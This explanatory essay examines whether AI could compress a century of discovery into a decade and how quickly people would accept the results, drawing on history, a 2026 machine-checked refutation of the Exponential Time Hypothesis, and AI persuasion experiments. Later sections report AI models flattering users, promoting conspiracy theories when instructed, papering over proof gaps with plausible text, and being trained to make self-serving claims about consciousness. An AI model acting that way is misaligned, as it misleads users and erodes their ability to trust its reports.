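Scholars proposed a moving Earth, multiple sources for the Pentateuch, deep time and common descent over a span of 316 years, so people often had decades to argue about one idea before the next appeared. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drastically shorten those intervals. They expect it to drive a century's worth of technological and intellectual progress in less than ten years.

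### The case for a compressed century

Their argument starts with how fast research effort grows. Human effort, adjusted for productivity, grows about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work a given amount of computing power could do, at a fixed level of ability, was growing roughly tenfold a year. Together, these trends increase AI's research capacity 25-fold a year. This matters little while AI does a tiny share of research, but once AI contributes as much as humans, it would account for nearly all the growth in total research effort.

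Research effort has diminishing returns because easy discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, its capacity grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

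If several such discoveries arrived within a decade, people would not think any faster to keep up. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the century after 1925 happening at ten times its actual speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. The effect would be the same if technology advanced at its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

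New truths could disrupt society as heliocentrism and evolution did, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect the greater danger is that people will not take these truths seriously enough. Institutions change slowly, some people benefit from outdated methods, and many may become wary of any argument that comes from an AI. Important decisions will be worse if people ignore truths that bear on them.

### Reasons to doubt so large a speed-up

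Much research depends on experiments that more thinking cannot speed up. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. The paper argues that the slowest field does not set the overall pace, because a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

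This answer defends the forecast but makes it less relevant to worldviews. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, some with machine-checked proofs, so part of the forecast already looks sound. But those results did not require anyone to give up a belief about God or humanity's place in the world. MacAskill was unsure how much even complete knowledge of mathematics would change the world.

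He told the podcast that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, do not share many of his views on this subject. They tend to expect long-standing trends to continue. He trusts those who predicted the early spread of COVID-19 and AI progress by studying the underlying causes, but he acknowledges that he compared the two approaches only informally. His colleague Tom Davidson thinks there is about an even chance that AI research on AI software would keep accelerating itself, although the basic argument does not depend on that.

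The objection MacAskill takes most seriously is that people may not want such rapid change. No world government forbids human cloning, yet nobody has openly cloned a person. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced genetically edited twins, he drew international outcry and went to prison. Similar caution could slow AI research through many small restrictions, though MacAskill expects pressure against them to grow.

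The historical record also suggests a limit on how many such discoveries to expect in a decade. Three of the four main proposals appeared between 1753 and 1859, an unusually busy period. At ten times that pace, a decade would bring roughly three. Ten years could also bring a century's worth of progress without a discovery as unsettling as Darwin's.

### Which discoveries writers expect

MacAskill and Moorhouse name several subjects in which a breakthrough could change how people see the world, including consciousness, ethics, quantum gravity (the missing theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics) and anthropic reasoning (what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything). In the interview, MacAskill added the possibility of finding strong arguments that we live in a computer simulation or that there are no objective moral truths. Scientists are also looking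 for life beyond Earth.

| Possible finding | What reasoning alone could provide | What would still be slow |
|---|---|---|
| We probably live in a simulation | Most or all of the case | Finding any observation that could test it |
| There is no objective moral truth | Most or all of the case | Getting philosophers to agree on the premises |
| Some AI systems are conscious | Clearer theories and predictions | Experiments, and agreement on what counts as evidence |
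| Space and time differ radically from how they seem | A consistent theory of quantum gravity | Measurements that need new instruments |
| Life exists beyond Earth | New analyses of existing data | Further observations and tests of samples |

The findings that need no experiments could arrive first, but others may be settled sooner. Specialists can find little to dispute in a mathematical proof, but anyone who dislikes a philosophical argument's conclusion can reject one of its premises. The closest precedent is biblical criticism, which also lacked a single decisive observation. AI may therefore produce startling proposals much faster than decisive evidence.

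In the search for life beyond Earth, evidence can accumulate slowly even after a dramatic announcement. In April 2025 astronomers reported a possible sign of life in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star. That September NASA announced a potential sign of ancient life in a Martian rock. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues polled astrobiologists shortly after each announcement for *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. Of 496 respondents, 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on K2-18b, and 65.3% disagreed. For the Martian rock, 15.1% of 424 agreed and 44.6% disagreed.

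The rest were neutral, 28% in the first survey and 40% in the second. Vickers and colleagues suggest that specialists will soften their rejection of a claim well before they endorse it. This is plausible, but the surveys concerned two different claims and did not track individuals, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. The team plans to repeat both surveys in 2028. Astronomer Lucian Walkowicz and philosopher Chelsea Haramia, who study reactions to such discoveries, expect the process to be similarly slow for intelligent life. In Science Friday's *What will our reaction be when we discover aliens?* (2026), Haramia said that confirmation could take years or even generations.

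### How many questions would be open at once

If discoveries keep arriving at a steady rate, the average number that a group has not yet accepted is

N = a × T

where a is the number of discoveries per year and T is the average acceptance lag in years. With one discovery every two years and a ten-year lag among specialists, N is 0.5 × 10, or five. The table gives the result for other rates and lags.

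| Discoveries arrive | 3-year lag | 10-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 1.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Three per decade | 0.9 | 3 | 12 |
| Every 10 years | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |

These averages assume that discoveries have been arriving for at least as long as the lag. In a burst that lasts only a decade, the number of unaccepted discoveries builds up more gradually. Suppose five discoveries arrive in years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Specialists with a ten-year lag accept the first in year 10 and the last in year 18, so all five are unaccepted between years 8 and 10. A public with a 40-year lag accepts the first in year 40 and the last in year 48, so all five are unaccepted from year 8 to year 40.

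The choice of lag matters most in this calculation. Historical lags range from five years or less, for geologists to accept human antiquity, to more than 150 years, for the American public to accept human evolution. If the lag is counted from the proposal instead of the decisive evidence, specialists' lags are often much longer, and many more questions are open.

The formula also treats the lags as independent. That is reasonable for specialists, since cosmologists and neuroscientists can work through their own problems at the same time. But a legislature, a church or a school curriculum committee has limited time. If it can deal with one discovery every three years and a new one arrives every two, its backlog grows by one every six years, and the lag keeps getting longer while this continues. The formula doesn't allow for a discovery that a group never accepts, which would stay open permanently.

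### Whether one discovery helps the next

Geologists had already accepted deep time, so they did not have to give up a belief in a young Earth to accept Darwin's theory or human antiquity. But scientists still disagreed about the Earth's exact age, and for decades critics could use Kelvin's low estimates against natural selection. A discovery therefore seems to support the next one only after specialists have settled the part that the next one depends on. If several discoveries arrived within a decade, more of the earlier questions would still be open when each new one appeared, so each discovery would provide less support for the next and give critics more grounds for objection.

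The public can also come to see separate findings as a single threat. *Essays and Reviews* appeared within months of the *Origin*, and many English clergymen faced biblical criticism and evolution together. A century later, *The Genesis Flood* treated the age of the rocks, the origin of species and the reliability of Genesis as one question, whether to trust the Bible. Young-earth creationism then revived, although changes in politics and school textbooks may have contributed as much as combining the questions did.

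People sometimes accept some of the discoveries and reject others. Conservative churches that reject evolution now accept that the Earth moves, and many American creationists accept that dinosaurs died out millions of years ago. Discoveries that arrive close together become linked in people's minds only if someone persuades them that the discoveries belong together.

Several discoveries would be unusually easy to reject together if AI had made them all. A person who distrusts AI could reject five unrelated findings for that reason alone, whereas Copernicus, Hutton and Darwin had no single source that people could distrust. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly fear that if people know AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may resist true claims as well as false ones.

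### Acting on beliefs that most voters don't share

Governments already act on findings that much of the public rejects. American courts have kept creationism out of public school science lessons for decades, although about half of Americans want it in the curriculum. In Victorian England, the Privy Council protected clergymen who questioned the Bible, despite protests from thousands of their colleagues. In both cases unelected judges made the decision, and it affected the daily lives of those who objected very little.

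A finding that some AI systems are conscious would be harder to handle this way. If most specialists believed it but most voters did not, a government that protected those systems would be asking voters to make sacrifices for a belief they did not share. If the government did nothing and the specialists were right, companies might go on mistreating enormous numbers of conscious beings.

Companies would also have an interest in what people believed, as tobacco companies did when they disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades. Unlike tobacco companies, AI developers could train their products to make claims that suited them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect customers to want companions that seem to have feelings, which would encourage developers to build them whether or not the feelings were real. But developers would also have a reason to train AI systems to deny being conscious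 or to say they enjoy serving people, since this would avoid awkward questions about the systems' rights. Either way, the systems' statements would be poor evidence of whether they were conscious.

People outside government might take a new finding seriously before officials do. MacAskill expects private companies to rely on AI advice well before governments do, because officials have to follow rules on privacy and procurement. Politicians might also listen only to advice they already like, as many do with human advisers. The most important gap in acceptance could then be between a few AI companies and everyone else, including most of the scholars, clergy and officials who used to decide what was taught and printed.

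### Epistemic collapse or ordinary disagreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on human reasoning to be mixed but probably positive overall. The essay *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* is much more pessimistic. Its author is 70% confident that very rapid AI progress would cause "a systemic breakdown of how humanity decides what is true", but only 30% confident in the essay's more specific claims, and now considers much of its language overly dramatic.

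The essay mainly argues that the usual remedies depend on stability. Fact-checking works when people agree on what counts as evidence, and an AI forecaster can earn trust only by being right for a long time. If fundamental beliefs kept changing, some people might accept everything AI told them, others might reject all of it, and many might swing between the two. To show how badly people adapt, the essay claims that only about 41% of humanity accepts evolution. That figure is doubtful, since the median in Pew's survey of 20 countries and territories was 74%.

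A reader replied that false beliefs about remote questions do little harm. People can be wrong about the age of the Earth and still live normally, but they quickly learn which side of the road to drive on. The reader added that nearly everyone already relies on others for most of what they know. Few people have checked for themselves that the Earth goes around the Sun.

History mostly suggests that a society can keep functioning while many of its people reject or dispute such discoveries. Many Americans don't know that the Earth orbits the Sun or reject evolution, yet the country can still establish facts. Germany and Britain also kept functioning during their long disputes over the Bible.

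But relying on experts works only if the experts roughly agree. During most of those disputes, specialists had settled the main point and the public lagged behind. If specialists disagreed on five questions at once, people would have nobody to rely on for any of them, and if the questions concerned consciousness or ethics, the answers could affect what people ought to do. The danger of collapse therefore depends more on how long specialists take to agree than on how long the public takes to follow, and also on whether the findings have practical consequences. A more hopeful update to the essay, from March 2026, says that society could probably avoid collapse if it adopted AI tools that help people reason together, but calls that "a big if".

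### What people expect of themselves and of others

Predictions of panic over extraterrestrial life are a modest test of these fears. In 1953 an American government panel warned of mass hysteria over unidentified flying objects, and a quarter of Americans in a later poll expected people to panic if scientists discovered alien life. For *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues asked 501 Americans to write about how they would respond if scientists found microbes beyond Earth. In a computer count of emotional words, positive words made up 5.1% of the average answer and negative words 1.3%.

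When the same people described how humanity would react, the figures were 3.8% and 3.0%. They still expected the response to be positive on balance, but much less so than their own.

Kwon and colleagues gave another 256 people a real newspaper article from 1996 about possible fossils in a Martian meteorite, with the date removed. The readers' responses contained 4.7% positive words and 0.5% negative ones. According to Scientific American's *Is Humanity Ready for the Discovery of Alien Life?*, some readers probably realised that the story was old. A comparison group of 249 people who read about the creation of a synthetic cell also used more positive than negative words, but the difference was smaller.

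One result seems to contradict the rest. Participants in the first experiment also rated how much they agreed that they would be concerned about risks and excited about rewards. The averages were 4.0 for risks and 2.5 for rewards, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as greater concern about risks. But on the scale they describe, 1 means strong agreement and 7 means strong disagreement. Unless the researchers reversed the scores, participants agreed more strongly that they would be excited about rewards than concerned about risks.

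These experiments measured only how people reacted to news of microbes in the first few minutes, and the participants were Americans paid a dollar to answer an online survey. Responding in positive words does not show that someone believes the news or has changed any other belief because of it. The researchers did not ask about religion. Michael Varnum, one of the team, said at a press briefing that people would not be happy about a hostile armada near Jupiter (National Geographic, 2018).

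In *The Peters ETI Religious Crisis Survey*, theologian Ted Peters and science teacher Julie Froehlig tested the common prediction that contact with intelligent aliens would throw the world's religions into crisis. Counterbalance's totals for the survey show that only 4% of respondents thought their own beliefs would face a crisis, while 11% thought their religious tradition would. Respondents were more pessimistic about the world's religions in general. According to Counterbalance's *Analysis of Responses to Questions 3-5*, 34% of religious respondents expected a crisis, compared with 69% of those without a religion.

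Both studies found that people expected others to cope less well than they would themselves, much as many people wrongly assume that a religious person would struggle to accept evolution. Overconfidence about their own reactions may explain some of this gap. But forecasts of mass panic are still weak evidence that panic will occur, since they often come from people who don't expect to panic themselves.

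Alien life may also be too easy a test. In Verasight's *Most Americans lean toward believing in extraterrestrial life* (2026), 56% of American adults leaned towards believing that it exists, and 23% leaned the other way. A confirmed discovery would support what most of them already thought. If they learned that an AI system was conscious, or that morality had no objective basis, they might have to give up something they believed.

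## Whether AI can shorten the time to acceptance

In October 2026 computer scientists had to give up the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which they had widely believed for 27 years, after an OpenAI model refuted it and the company published a machine-checked proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It says that a certain type of logic puzzle is unavoidably slow to solve. Some computer scientists gave it up within two days.

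### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians who read a long proof usually check the steps that look doubtful and take some of the rest on trust. According to Fortune (2026), experts can need months of explanation before they trust a proof of several hundred pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, told the magazine that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Unlike a human colleague, a model has no reputation to lose by doing this.

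Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets people check a proof without relying on its author's reputation. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The test is the same whether the proof comes from an expert, a crank or a language model, and any sceptic with a computer can repeat it.

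Readers still have to trust Lean's kernel and check what the theorem says. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the announcement claims. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi made this point about an earlier set of results. For example, a careless definition of an algorithm's running time could leave out some of the computation. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so they take far less work to check.

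### Two days in October

The puzzle in the hypothesis, called 3-SAT, has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for three of the switches, and at least one of the three must be in its specified position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, which is about a thousand for ten switches and far too many to try for several hundred. There were faster methods than trying every setting, but their running time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis was that exponential growth is unavoidable: for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

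OpenAI's algorithm needs about

2^(K × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind offer no gain on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, vastly more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could have tested the claim by timing the algorithm, so theorists had only the proof to go on.

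OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Two days later the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published what they called an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. Other theorists were already writing papers on the consequences. A few were more guarded. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the two companies' preprints "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

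No one surveyed computer scientists, and people who blog about a result within two days may make up their minds faster than their colleagues. But those who accepted the result must have changed their minds, since hardly any specialists retire or die in a few weeks.

They had another reason besides the machine check. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside examination, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The company neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before publication. A reader who knew nothing about Lean could still have been impressed that the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis were helping to present its refutation.

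In 2026, an OpenAI model proved a theorem that the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen had wanted to prove since 2016. Yuen had not yet digested the proof when he wrote *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, but he presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version.

It also helped that theorists had never had strong grounds for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published his notes from two years earlier there in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons for believing the hypothesis were that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and that it was "just my opinion". Strong confidence did not necessarily delay acceptance, though. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω, a number describing how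 fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, was exactly 2. OpenAI's proof that ω is 9/4 is dated 24 November, and by the next day Aaronson had written that the answer was finally known.

Understanding a result takes longer than accepting it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into knowledge. Williams's group plans a fully readable proof, an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that checking proofs with Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them. If researchers accept results before they can explain them, they will also find it harder to persuade anyone else.

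### What became of the results that relied on it

Theorists had proved hundreds or thousands of statements of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". Those proofs are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard. Some of the problems turned out to be easier than the hypothesis implied, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked, which people can translate into 3-SAT without making it much bigger. Other problems are unaffected. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, are no faster than before, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

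*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed how to save many of the old results by replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The 1990 hypothesis rules out only algorithms that solve 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1-ε)) steps for some fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it. Suppose a translation turns a 3-SAT puzzle of size s into another problem of size s². The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the exponent in that problem's running time on inputs of size n could not grow more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out n^0.49 and n^0.499. The most precise results, which depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent, are lost.

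Another researcher, Pasin Manurangsi, had posted an equivalent replacement one day after OpenAI's announcement. Brunner and colleagues contrast this recovery with a *Wired* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". Like the gap reading of Genesis, the replacement is a compromise that accepts the new finding. It may not last, and Brunner and colleagues list still weaker assumptions to fall back on. Gasarch joked that one of his own replacements would hold only until AI broke it too.

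### Why geology and biblical criticism are different

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the disputes in the four histories were mostly about premises. If Lean had existed in 1863, Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age would have passed its check, because the mistake was in an assumption, not the mathematics. No geometrical proof could have decided between Tycho and Copernicus. A proof checker also could not have shown geologists whether anyone had disturbed the floor of Brixham cave, or theologians whether an editor had combined two accounts of the Flood.

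AI could still help specialists in these fields agree sooner. Perry published the best objection to Kelvin's method 32 years after Kelvin's paper, and an AI system that tested every assumption in the calculation might have found it in an afternoon. AI could also search old data for overlooked evidence, or suggest which measurement would best distinguish two theories. But where agreement depends on new measurements, AI mostly shortens the time between them.

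Specialists in an interpretive field would also have to decide how far to trust an AI's judgement, whereas mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof. Another reason the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an easy case is that no church, party or school had a stake in it.

### Conversations that change beliefs

Most people will never read a proof or examine a rock layer, but they can ask a chatbot about either. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) ran the best-known test of whether this changes minds, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the specific evidence that some participants had given, and discussed an unrelated subject with others.

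Arguing with the model reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of these participants ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still believed the theory, but less firmly. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In later experiments, the same researchers found that the effect depended on facts, since the model largely failed when told to persuade without evidence.

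Larger experiments on politics found less durable effects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but more of those claims were wrong.

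Firm loyalties seem to limit how much a conversation can change people's views. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates before national elections. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American candidates were unusually well known and the parties unusually far apart, and either could explain the smaller effect.

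There is some evidence that talking with an AI can make people who doubt human-caused climate change slightly more accepting of it. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) studied 3,290 people who talked with GPT-3, an early model much weaker than current ones, about either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. The strongest doubters of human-caused climate change liked the conversation least, but afterwards they had moved about 6% closer to the accepting end of the scale.

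None of these experiments tested belief in evolution or in God. If conversations worked as well on creationism as they did on conspiracy theories, and a quarter of American creationists changed their minds, the creationist share in Gallup's poll would fall by about 9 points, more than it fell between 1982 and 2024. But a belief shared with family and congregation is probably harder to change than a theory about the Moon landings. The experimenters also paid people to have the conversations, while creationists outside an experiment have no particular reason to start one.

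### Whether people trust AI

Surveys have measured people's attitudes to AI in general more than whether they would believe a discovery it made. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. About two thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, but 73% thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Americans who welcome an AI-designed drug may therefore object to claims about God or the soul that come from AI.

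In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were concerned about AI. Trust in scientists differed much more by party. In 2024, 88% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In principle, then, a Republican who distrusts climate scientists might listen to an AI that isn't affiliated with a party. This advantage could disappear quickly if one party adopted AI as a cause, or if people came to see particular assistants as left-wing or right-wing.

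Trust in AI also varies between countries. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. If trust affects acceptance, AI-made discoveries could spread fastest in places that were late to accept the earlier discoveries.

### Persuasion that works against the truth

AI models can strengthen false beliefs as well as weaken them. In experiments with 2,724 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Participants rated the model more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy.

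In the same experiments, telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a second, corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs it had created. This suggests that true claims have an advantage when the model is told to be accurate. But whoever runs the model decides whether to give that instruction, and a tobacco company in 1954 would not have done so.

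Ordinary assistants may also flatter users by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. Users preferred the flattering answers and trusted them more, so companies have a commercial reason to keep providing them. The persuasion experiments avoided this problem by telling the model to disagree. Outside an experiment, someone who believes in a young Earth can ask for help defending that belief and will often get it. Developers can train models to flatter less, but users can switch to a different assistant.

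MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that people might respond to all this by refusing to listen to machines, but there is little sign of it so far. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI and found that labelling the arguments as AI-written made them no less persuasive. Conspiracy believers were also persuaded as easily when they knew they were talking to an AI as when they thought it was a human expert. But each of these experiments lasted minutes. People who encounter persuasive AI every day, some of it used to sell things, may learn to ignore its claims, true and false alike, much as they learned to ignore spam. Nobody has run an experiment long enough to find out.

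### What AI could change and what it leaves alone

AI has more effect on the evidence that specialists need than on the other causes that set the pace of acceptance in the past. In mathematics, it can supply a claim and its decisive evidence on the same day. In other fields, it could make decisive evidence available sooner, but how much sooner depends on experiments.

AI could also supply compromise positions. An assistant could tell a worried believer within seconds how to accept evolution and still credit God, an option that made a large difference in Pew's wording experiment. It could as easily invent a compromise like Tycho's system, which denied that the Earth moves. An assistant trained to please its user has no reason to favor compromises that accept the discovery over those that reject it.

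Group identity is harder to change. In a private conversation with an AI, a person can express doubts without the rest of their group hearing. But that person still lives among people who hold the old view, and may find it easier to return to it. These conversations could have more effect if many members of a group had them at about the same time and discovered that others had doubts too, but no experiment has tested this.

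School curricula change when boards and legislatures vote, however quickly AI produces new findings. Pupils can ask an assistant about a subject their school avoids, but Arold found large effects when states taught evolution to all pupils, including those who would never have asked. Governments can also control assistants. China already requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to follow official political values, and a state that wanted to suppress a discovery could require companies to make their chatbots deny it. A government can reach millions of people by ordering one change to an assistant, whereas Rome had to rely on owners to correct their own copies of Copernicus's book.

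Generations replace each other at the same rate whether a decade brings one such discovery or five. Most people who hear about a discovery in its first ten years grew up without it. If conversations with AI fail to change their minds, widespread acceptance will still depend on younger generations replacing them.
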